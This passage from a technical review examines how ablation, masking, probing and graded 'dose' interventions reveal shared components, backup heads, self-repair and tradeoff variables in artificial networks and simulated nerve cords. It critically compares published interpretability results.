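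This argument covers only random damage. Researchers who study artificial networks often search for the components whose removal has the most selective effect, and a good search can find a set that random damage would almost never hit. A selective effect found through a long search is therefore weaker evidence of a natural division in the network than one that ordinary lesions at the same site usually produce.

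Plaut's result doesn't seem to depend on his particular design. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* reports the same kind of result in a network with a flatter structure. *Commentary on Thomas* describes similar models of other double dissociations, such as that between regular and irregular past tenses, in which a single integrated system replaces two separate ones. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't reliably reveal cognitive structure in general, and that researchers have to judge each case individually, together with other evidence.

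### Finding a variable that two tasks share

The studies of the chip and the reading network tested whether ablation can suggest specialised parts that don't exist. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested whether it can find a real variable shared by two tasks. They trained a one-layer transformer on two modular arithmetic tasks. Each input contained a marker for the task and three numbers, a, b and c. Both tasks depended on a mod 29, the remainder when a is divided by 29. Task 1 also depended on b mod 31, and Task 2 on c mod 23.

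To find the neurons that compute *a* mod 29, Lepori and colleagues labelled every input with its value of *a* mod 29. For example, inputs with *a* = 30 and *a* = 59 have the same label, because both numbers leave a remainder of 1. They then froze the network's weights and gave each neuron in a block a switch that could keep it or remove it. An optimiser adjusted the switches until the block gave similar outputs for inputs with the same label and different outputs for the rest. The neurons it kept formed the circuit, and a penalty on their number kept the circuit small. To test the circuit, they stored one of its outputs for each label and checked whether its output for a new input was closest to the stored output with the same label. Finally, they ablated the circuit by reversing the switches.

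| Circuit removed | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, found with Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a mod 29, found with Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b mod 31, used only by Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c mod 23, used only by Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the shared circuit destroyed performance on both tasks, as it should have. Removing either of the other circuits destroyed performance on the task that used it and also greatly impaired the other, though less severely. Even this partial selectivity depended on which weights the researchers ablated. The circuits for b and c overlapped almost completely in one of the attention block's two weight matrices and were mostly distinct in the other. After seeing this overlap, Lepori and colleagues ablated weights only in the matrix where the circuits were mostly distinct.

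They also tried amnesic probing on the same network. This method erases from the activations all the information about a variable that a linear classifier could read. Every erasure, whether of the shared variable or of one that only a single task used, left performance on both tasks below 5 per cent, so the method did too much damage to show which variable was shared.

A second check was whether the tests would report variables that a network doesn't use. Lepori and colleagues trained another network to compute a² − b², which equals (a + b)(a − b), so it could have used either formula. Circuit probing returned circuits for a² and −b², and removing either one cut accuracy to below 1 per cent. It returned empty circuits for a + b and a − b. This agreed with evidence from other methods that the network used a² and b².

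The third network computed a² + b, so it did not need b². Circuit probing nevertheless returned a set of neurons for b², and removing them destroyed the network's accuracy. The earlier check had shown that these neurons did not compute b², because they identified its value only 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Without that check, the ablation would have suggested that the network relied on b².

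The evidence for the shared variable in the two-task network is stronger, because Lepori and colleagues also used activation patching to insert the value of a mod 29 from another input. In 93 per cent of cases on both tasks, the answer changed to the one the inserted value implied.

### Why this success doesn't extend to tradeoffs

Both tasks need the correct value of a mod 29, so any error in it hurts both. The tasks never push the variable in opposite directions, so the cancellation described for s in the example with a, b and s doesn't occur.

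The tasks would conflict if, for example, Task 1 were to compute a mod 29 and Task 2 were to compute a mod 30, but the network had room to compute only one remainder and gave it as the answer to both. For a from 0 to 112, the two remainders are equal only when a is 28 or less.

| What the network computes | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a mod 29 | 100% | 26% |
| a mod 30 | 26% | 100% |
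| Always 0 (circuit ablated) | 4% | 4% |

If the network computes *a* mod 29, ablating the circuit lowers the scores on both tasks, as it did in the real experiment. A researcher would correctly conclude that both tasks use the circuit. But the divisor is a tradeoff variable, and the researcher would learn this only by changing it from 29 to 30.

Circuit probing would not find the divisor either, because the divisor is the same for every input, so all the inputs would have the same label. The optimiser compares an output's distance from outputs with the same label to its distance from all outputs. With only one label, the two sets of outputs are identical, so every choice of neurons gets the same score, and the penalty on size favours an empty circuit. Even with a variable that does change between inputs, Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their circuits to replace one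 value with another, because they don't know how the circuits in a block combine. The successful replacements on the two-task network were made with a separate method.

### Weight masks with sharing built in

Researchers can also search for the parts of a network that a task needs without first proposing a variable. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and gave every weight a switch. They trained the switches on examples of one task, with a penalty for each weight kept. The resulting mask marks the weights that remain, which are enough for the task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps all the others.

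In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps, and a feedforward network, which processes it in one pass. Each network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. One adder could have computed both, but the masks for the two sums had few weights in common.

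| Weights removed | LSTM: a + b, c + d | Feedforward: a + b, c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 2%, 100% | 20%, 94% |
| Those for c + d | 99%, 2% | 92%, 21% |

This is a strong double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. It correctly shows that the two sums use different weights, but it would be wrong to conclude that they use different kinds of computation, as theorists often do when they see a double dissociation in patients.

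The lack of overlap could also have meant that the masks were unable to detect sharing. To rule this out, Csordás and colleagues built sharing into the feedforward network. After training, they copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, so that the hidden layers processed both pairs of numbers in the same way. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, as they should have, and still had nothing in common in the first and last layers, where each sum had its own copy of the weights.

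As with a mod 29, though, both sums depended on the shared weights in the same way. The masks also couldn't have shown whether a larger or smaller weight would help one sum and hurt the other, because they only keep or remove each weight. Csordás and colleagues ruled out intermediate settings on purpose, since rescaling the weights might have changed what the network computed. That makes sense for finding the weights behind an existing function, but it excludes the changes that would reveal a tradeoff.

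The results were less clear when two operations shared their inputs and outputs. In a feedforward network that could add or multiply the same two numbers, removing the weights for addition cut addition to 13 per cent and multiplication to 69 per cent. Removing the weights for multiplication cut multiplication to 17 per cent and addition to 20 per cent, but multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, so that lesion was also much larger.

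The number of weights two tasks appear to share depends partly on the settings of the search. If the penalty for keeping weights is too weak, the masks retain weights that neither task needs, which can then look shared. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained a mask on the full task, raised the penalty until performance began to fall, and then lowered it slightly. The overlap also varied with the size of the network. For these reasons, they rely more on the damage caused by removing weights than on the number of shared weights.

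The network also had some redundancy. When the hidden-layer weights for one sum were removed but all the input and output weights were left in place, it still scored around 90 per cent on both sums. Other parts of the hidden layers could evidently do the same computation, as long as their connections to the input and output remained intact.

### Two tasks in a simulated nerve cord

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) used simulations based on connectomes to look for small sets of neurons that are enough to perform a task. They removed neurons in stages and checked whether the simulation could still do the task.

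The searches were first tried on artificial networks of 40 or 60 neurons with a planted three-neuron circuit that produces a rhythm. They kept all three neurons in every condition, but usually kept many others too. The final set averaged from about 7 neurons to 58, depending on the condition. Keeping 58 out of 60 neurons is a weak test of whether a search can find the circuit, because removing two neurons at random would spare it about nine times in ten.

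Mahdavi and colleagues then tested a published model of the part of a fruit fly's nerve cord that controls walking. It has 4,604 neurons, including 144 motor neurons, which drive the muscles. Stimulating one neuron that carries commands from the brain makes the motor neurons fire rhythmically. Earlier researchers had found that the rhythm continues with only the stimulated neuron, the motor neurons and three others, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed any one of those three from the reduced circuit, the rhythm failed in all 32 test runs.

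They then kept the simulation the same and changed the task. The first task required the average strength of the rhythm among active motor neurons to reach a threshold. The second required enough individual motor neurons to oscillate. The searches always kept the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, so only the other neurons could differ between the tasks. The best set for the first task had ten of these other neurons, and the best set for the second had four. The two sets shared three of their 11 distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.273.

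Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the same circuit needs largely different neurons for different tasks. The low overlap is less striking given the sizes of the sets, because a set of four and a set of ten can't overlap by more than 0.4. Three of the four neurons for the second task were also in the set for the first. The search also didn't prove that the first task needs all ten neurons. The three neurons in the published circuit were enough for it too, and two of them were also in the set for the second task, an overlap of 0.4. Mahdavi and colleagues also warn that the second task was easier, since roughly one oscillating motor neuron was enough to pass.

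Two of the three shared neurons, 277 and 617, are essential to the rhythm in the reduced circuit. A researcher who kept only the neurons specific to one task would discard these two and keep eight others, most of which the rhythm may not need. The evidence that 277 and 617 are the right neurons is limited, because the published circuit came from the same simulator and objective. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore treat its recovery as a consistency check rather than independent confirmation.

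### When the test found the right answer

Ablation and masking correctly identified sharing when the researchers had built it in or had a specific variable to look for, and when every task needed the same thing from the shared part. The removal also had to be narrow enough to leave other functions working, which circuit probing partly achieved and amnesic probing did not. When spare parts could take over, as in the network with two sums, removing the parts a task normally used did not always impair it.

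The errors in the chip and the reading network arose instead because the researchers' categories, such as games or kinds of word, didn't match the way each system divided its work. More precise lesions wouldn't have corrected these errors, because the lesions already showed accurately which behaviours failed. The researchers could recognise the errors only because they knew from other evidence how each system worked.

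None of these systems contained a known tradeoff variable. The control that Csordás and colleagues used suggests a way to add one. A researcher could build a network in which two tasks share several weights and need the same value for all but one of them. Ablation might well identify all the shared weights as important, but picking out the one on which the tasks disagree would be a harder test.

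## Removing components from trained networks

Nobody has a full description of how a large trained network works, so researchers can't check ablation results against a known answer. They can compare the results with other evidence of which components matter, or ablate several components together and see whether the damage equals the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. Ablation results from image classifiers were among the first to fail such checks.

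### Selective neurons in image classifiers

A neuron that responds strongly to pictures of cats and weakly to everything else seems to be the part that recognises cats, so removing it should make the network perform worse. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using three networks: one that read handwritten digits, one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and one that sorted larger photographs into 1,000 classes. They held one neuron at a time at zero and recorded how much the loss on new images rose. In the two photograph networks, which apply each small filter across a whole picture, they zeroed a filter's entire output.

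They also computed each neuron's selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Greater selectivity did not reliably predict greater importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the ten-class photograph network, where the more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

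The choice of score explains part of this. Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes together. If a neuron served only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then got every example of that class wrong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes a reanalysis that instead used the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. The correlation was still weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant even by this measure.

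Replacing activations with zero (zero ablation) does more damage than replacing them with their mean (mean ablation) in some networks, and less in others. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage in the ten-class network. In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, zero ablation did more damage for the typical component.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports on a digit-recognition network small enough to examine neuron by neuron. It had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and classified 94.6 per cent of test digits correctly. The researchers removed a neuron by setting all its incoming weights to zero.

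| Neuron removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 points | 1 fell much more than the others |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect on any digit |

Neuron 19 is the easiest to describe because it is used mostly for the digit 1, but neuron 12 is about four times as important to the network. A search for neurons with a single function would pick neuron 19 and discard neuron 12.

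The result for neuron 3 is the most relevant to tradeoffs. Removing it improved accuracy on fives while overall accuracy fell by a quarter, and the researchers suggest that training had sacrificed a few digits to get many more right. But the damaged network may just have answered "5" more often. That would raise its accuracy on fives, which counts only how many real fives it labels "5", without making it any better at recognising them. Counting how often it called other digits "5" would help to test this explanation. The experiment also compares only two states of the neuron, so it can't show whether a small change would shift the balance between digits gradually.

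When the same researchers removed neurons in pairs, the damage was greater than the sum of the two separate removals, which suggests that some neurons can cover for each other. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random neurons, can encourage this. Morcos and colleagues point out that copying the same information into several neurons protects a network against dropout, but that copies beyond what the dropout rate requires bring no further benefit. They trained networks with dropout on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed more and more neurons. Accuracy held up until the share removed passed the share that dropout had switched off, then fell quickly.

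### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing a component from a language model sometimes does little damage because other components change their behaviour in response. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small and the naming task that Li and Janson used. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and in the intact model the right name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57 on average. The circuit mapped for this task includes three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output.

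In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing those three name-mover heads reduces the lead by only 0.28, to 2.29, because eight other heads, the backup name-movers, make up most of the loss. Removing the name-movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Other researchers removed whole layers from a different language model and found that later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

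Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary text. Their measurement relies on the residual stream, a running total to which every head and every block of neurons in a transformer adds its output. The model computes its logits from the final total, so a researcher can work out how much a component's own output adds to the logit of the correct word. Rushing and Nanda call this amount the component's direct effect. The rest of the measurement goes as follows:

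1. In the intact model, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word.
2. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which brings its contribution to about zero.
3. If no other component changed, the logit would fall by 0.5.
4. It falls by only 0.2, so changes elsewhere in the model have made up 0.3. That is the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of its training text, then repeated the test on other models. In each model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely, even for the same head. It might cancel the drop in the correct word's logit in one case, hardly reduce it in another, and raise the logit above its original value in a third. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely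 to have a single explanation, and they traced two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One of them is a matter of scale. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else a little larger. If S′ is the value after the removal, and no later component changes its output, then

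change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The two per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has compensated for the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where it mattered most, the residual stream shrank in 91 per cent of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they warn that the figure is not precise.

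The other mechanism involves neurons that oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But different texts involved different neurons. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the words.

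Neither mechanism requires spare parts that act only after a failure. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative idea that is closer to this. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest may do it and leave a signal that it is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. The backup name-movers provide some support for this idea, since they move names in other kinds of text and also start to do so when given the input that the main name-movers normally receive. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have a backup, which is evidence against it.

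Ablation should still reveal most of a model's important components, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. However, Rushing and Nanda measured only direct effects, so their results don't cover heads that work by changing what later components do rather than by adding to the logit themselves. A variable that sets the balance between objectives could easily work that way.

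### Finding backups by removing the main components first

Two papers published in 2026 give different accounts of backups. Gong and colleagues, in July, treat them as dormant components. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Any score computed from those measurements on the intact model must therefore be the same for both. Mueller's analysis of preemption is consistent with this, since in his account a backup becomes visible only once the main component is disabled.

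Their method, conditional co-ablation, makes that comparison directly:

1. The researcher chooses a set of main components, such as the three name-movers.
2. With the main set in place, the researcher removes each other head in turn and measures how much the model's output changes.
3. With the main set removed, the researcher again removes each other head and measures the further change.
4. The score for a head is the second change minus the first.

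Suppose either of two units, a main one and a backup, can do one part of a task. A third unit is idle, and a fourth does another part that the task always needs.

| Unit removed | Effect with the main unit on | Effect with the main unit off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit that is always needed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the outcome can still get worse once the main unit is off, as it can when the backup is working. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of heads, whereas calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of heads.

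On the naming task, conditional co-ablation ranked the eight known backups well. A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best score that used only the intact model and 75.8 per cent for a score that used only the effect after removal. Average precision, a stricter measure of whether the backups come at the very top of the list, was 0.557, where 1 is perfect and a random order gives about 0.06, so some other heads still ranked above known backups.

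Gong and colleagues ran two controls. First, they replaced the name-movers with other sets of three heads whose removal changed the model's behaviour and output by a similar amount. The success rate fell to about 40 per cent, so the method's success depended on which heads were removed and not just on damage in general. Second, they removed the name-movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that those eight could not compensate. The lead of the correct name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

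The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker than it first appears. The scores correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 held-out tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues also used the method on eight models other than GPT-2 to fill in incomplete circuits for continuing repeated sequences. The heads it chose did better than random heads in all eight models. They did better than heads already known to do similar work, a harder comparison, in five.

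### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that compensating components already oppose the main component before it is removed. They argue that removing it releases this opposition, which then looks like a response to the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for between 53 and 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer.

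Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of values. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Two invented pairs of statements show where ordinary ablations fall on this scale. In one pair, the neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and in the other it is 10 and 8. The mean of all four activations is 7.

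| Value given to the neuron on the true statement | Dose, pair with 8 and 2 | Dose, pair with 10 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value | +1 | +1 |
| The pair's midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The overall mean, 7 | +0.67 | −2 |
| Zero | −1.67 | −9 |

In both pairs, zero ablation pushes the neuron's signal past its value for the opposite answer rather than just removing it, and the overshoot is much larger in the second pair. Researchers who use zero, mean or resample ablation therefore change the signal by a different amount on every input, without choosing that amount. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

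At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the right answer. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, under the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, they found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when the core's signal is gone, and +4 when the signal points the wrong way. A researcher who compared only the intact model with a damaged one would think the damage had caused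 the component to start helping.

Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A nonzero slope does not show that the response is linear, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might also fit and that the response flattens beyond −1.

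The claim that self-repair has one explanation is broader than the evidence for it, which comes mainly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues also didn't sample directions at random. They chose them because their weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to those directions. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. But rescaling can still matter in experiments that delete components, because zero ablation shrinks the residual stream, while swapping one natural activation for another needn't.

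### What would decide between the two accounts

The accounts are closer than the words "dormant" and "already present" suggest. Gong and colleagues' proof concerns a backup with no effect in the intact model, but the eight real backups added 0.57 to the correct name's lead before the removal and 1.68 after it. Ahmad and colleagues applied their test to the naming circuit and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight line, all as counterweights. A counterweight, as they define it, can still help in the intact model. For example, a head with own = 2 and γ = −1 contributes 1 at the normal dose and 2 when the core's signal is gone.

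The accounts differ on what happens when the main component is weakened slightly. A dormant backup's contribution should rise only after the main component has weakened past some level, whereas the contribution of an opposition that is always present should change with even the smallest reduction. Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then all three name-movers and saw the backups contribute more at each step, but removing whole heads is too coarse to show whether a smaller reduction would have left the backups' contribution unchanged.

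Applying a series of small doses to the name-movers and recording each backup's contribution on individual sentences would show whether the backups switch on abruptly or have a standing response. Averaging over sentences can make abrupt switches look gradual. If a backup switched on abruptly in every sentence, but at a different dose in each, with those doses spread evenly between +1 and −1, its average contribution would rise in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statements, so their results favour a standing response without ruling out switches in individual cases.

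Counterweights are candidates for tradeoff variables whichever account is right. They lower the model's preference for the right answer on this task, yet training has left them in place, perhaps because they help with something else, such as keeping the model from being overconfident. Ahmad and colleagues scored only one task, so their experiment can't show whether they do.

A component that lowers a score may also just be a by-product of crowding, where a model packs many connections into a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures separately how much each connection in a one-layer transformer changed the output and whether it improved the predictions. A single connection typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, but some only hurt. One of these pushed the model to follow "IN" with "utions", a sequence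 that never occurs in its training data. The paper attributes such connections to crowding. To show that a component that lowers a score is instead part of a tradeoff, researchers would have to find another task that gets worse when it is removed.

### Does the damage add up?

If components back each other up, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found that joint removals did less than this sum, and also called that redundancy. He studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. He zeroed features singly, in pairs and in threes, and divided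 the effect of each joint removal on later features by the sum of the separate effects.

When features were removed together, the ratio of their combined effect to the sum of their individual effects was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. If three features each have an effect of 1 when removed alone, removing all three has an effect of about 1.8 instead of 3. Kendiukhov concludes that the features largely duplicate each other, and that the model contains no logic that requires several of them at once.

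The three simple arrangements used earlier to explain Shapley values show why the conclusion doesn't follow.

| How two units work | Cost of removing each alone | Cost of removing both | Joint cost ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 | Above any limit |
| Each contributes half | ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 and 1 | 1 | ½ |

Backups push the ratio above 1, as in the naming circuit, where it was 1.9. A mechanism that needs both units would produce a ratio below 1. Overlap could also produce one, for example if two features together push a third above its activation threshold and losing either silences it. The Geneformer ratios show that the features' effects overlap or depend on each other, but not that one feature can replace another. They also rest on only 20 pairs and eight triples, one of which mixed two pathways.

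Kendiukhov's wider survey is more useful for finding shared variables, because a feature that influences many others is a natural place to look for one, even if nobody can name the feature. He zeroed each of the 4,065 features active in one layer and counted how many later features changed. Of the 20 features with the most effects, eight had no known biological meaning. An earlier study had tested only 30 features, chosen because they were well labelled, and a search like that would miss all eight. Ahmad and colleagues could have missed influential directions in the same way, because they chose directions for their readable vocabulary.

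### Two sets of heads for one behaviour

Even a large, repeatable effect may not identify a unique mechanism. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, a language model that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed summary. In each head, a gate determines how strongly a new token overwrites the summary. Some gates open especially wide at boundaries, such as line breaks or the marker at the start of a text.

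Jiang and Zhang selected two sets of heads. Set A contained heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker, and set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 heads in B were also in A. They silenced each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the first few tokens of a text and at predicting line breaks. They then subtracted the damage caused by silencing the same number of random heads, so a negative number means that silencing the set did less damage than silencing random heads.

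| Model and prediction | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, first tokens | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, line breaks | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, first tokens | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, line breaks | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

In every row, at least one of the remaining sets still did more damage than random heads, but both did so only in the last row. If the few shared heads had been responsible for all the damage, the last two columns would both be near zero or below. In the smaller model, set A depended entirely on its 11 shared heads.

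Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single selection method finds a circuit but not the only one. The result shows that neither set of heads is the whole mechanism. It doesn't show that the model has two alternative mechanisms, because both sets can be necessary parts of the same one, as the fuel pump and the spark plugs are in a car. Showing that the sets are alternatives would require evidence that either one is enough when the other is missing.

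Ablation did show that set A serves more than one function. Silencing it in the larger model also stopped the model from retrieving a fact placed earlier in a text of 1,024 tokens. The intact model retrieved the fact in all 30 trials, the model with set A silenced in none, and the model with a random set of the same size silenced in all 30. The selection method had measured only responses to boundaries, so relying on it alone would have given too narrow a description of these heads. Both functions got worse without the heads, which shows that they share these components but gives no sign of a tradeoff between them.

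### Whether the located part is the one to change

People often locate a function in a network because they want to edit the model (change a particular behaviour) or make it unlearn something (remove knowledge or an ability). Even when ablation shows that a component is important, changing that component may not achieve either goal.

Deleting the naming circuit's three name-movers, the obvious target for unlearning, removes only 11 per cent of the correct name's lead. A thorough deletion would also have to include the backups, which the usual scores on the intact model rank only a little better than chance.

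A successful deletion may not last, either. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* repeatedly removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of a large photograph classifier and retrained what was left. Most of the lost accuracy returned within a single episode of retraining, even with up to 80 per cent of the layer's filters gone. The retraining used the original data, so the network may have learned the task again instead of recovering knowledge stored elsewhere. Either possibility would be a concern for someone trying to remove a dangerous ability, because a low score straight after the deletion doesn't show how much training would bring the ability back.

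To edit a network, a researcher also has to know which property of the located part to change. Jiang and Zhang found the heads in set A by the behaviour of their gates. Removing or flattening the gates' response to the input changed the loss by at most 0.16, whereas silencing the heads' output raised it by between 1.5 and 7.3. The heads mattered, but their gates' response to the input had little to do with why. However, the test left each gate's learned steady level unchanged, so it would have missed any effect of that level, just as mean ablation misses a fixed setting.

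The direction of a change can be equally hard to predict. Kendiukhov took 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones and amplified them in immature cells. All three features from a late layer shifted the model's output towards maturity in every cell, but the four from a middle layer mostly shifted it away. The shifts were very small, but choosing a feature by its activity alone would often have shifted the output the wrong way.

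A successful edit also doesn't prove that the function was located where the edit was made. Someone can silence a smoke alarm by raising its threshold, lowering its reading or cutting the wire to its siren. This matters less to someone who wants to control the balance between two objectives than to someone who wants to explain the network, because control requires only a quantity that shifts the balance smoothly and predictably. The dose experiments come closest to testing for such a quantity, since Ahmad and colleagues set the core to eight levels instead of deleting it. However, they scored only one objective at each level. Scoring a second would show whether any level improves one objective at the other's expense.

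## Double dissociations in trained networks

Testing two functions after every lesion can reveal that they share parts of the network, which testing only one could miss. The result depends on which parts the researcher damages, because two functions can use the same neurons and still be separable in another way.

### Neurons and subspaces

Two tasks can use the same neurons but different directions in activation space. Suppose a layer of two neurons carries a number a, which task A needs, and a number b, which task B needs. If one neuron's activation is a + b and the other's is a − b, zeroing either neuron disturbs both tasks, and a researcher would conclude from these ablations that the tasks can't be separated. But the activations add up to 2a and their difference is 2b, so setting the sum to zero while leaving the difference unchanged removes a and preserves b.

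Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for hidden separations of this kind. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix Q to get the same number of new coordinates, and divide these into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. To ablate a block, they set its coordinates to zero and use the inverse of Q to turn the result back into activations. They compare three kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

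- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the axes and keeps them at right angles, so a block can be a subspace that cuts across neurons. This is enough to separate a from b in the example.
- An invertible map can also stretch and tilt the axes, within a limit. It can separate two functions whose directions lie at 45 degrees to each other, which no rotation can do.

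For a network trained on known tasks, Saha and colleagues fit Q so that a simple readout can produce the answers to task A from block A alone, and the answers to task B from block B alone. They then ablate each block while the network performs both tasks, and calculate a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop, or 0 if this is negative.

In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, and a context signal that specified which of the two to report. The intact networks were right on 87.2 per cent of trials of each kind. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by 36.4 points and on colour by 3.6. Ablating the colour block lowered accuracy on colour by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing is right half the time, a complete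 dissociation, with one task reduced to guessing and the other unaffected, would give an index of only about 0.37. Only the invertible map produced a dissociation this strong, while permutations and rotations gave an index near zero at every block size tested.

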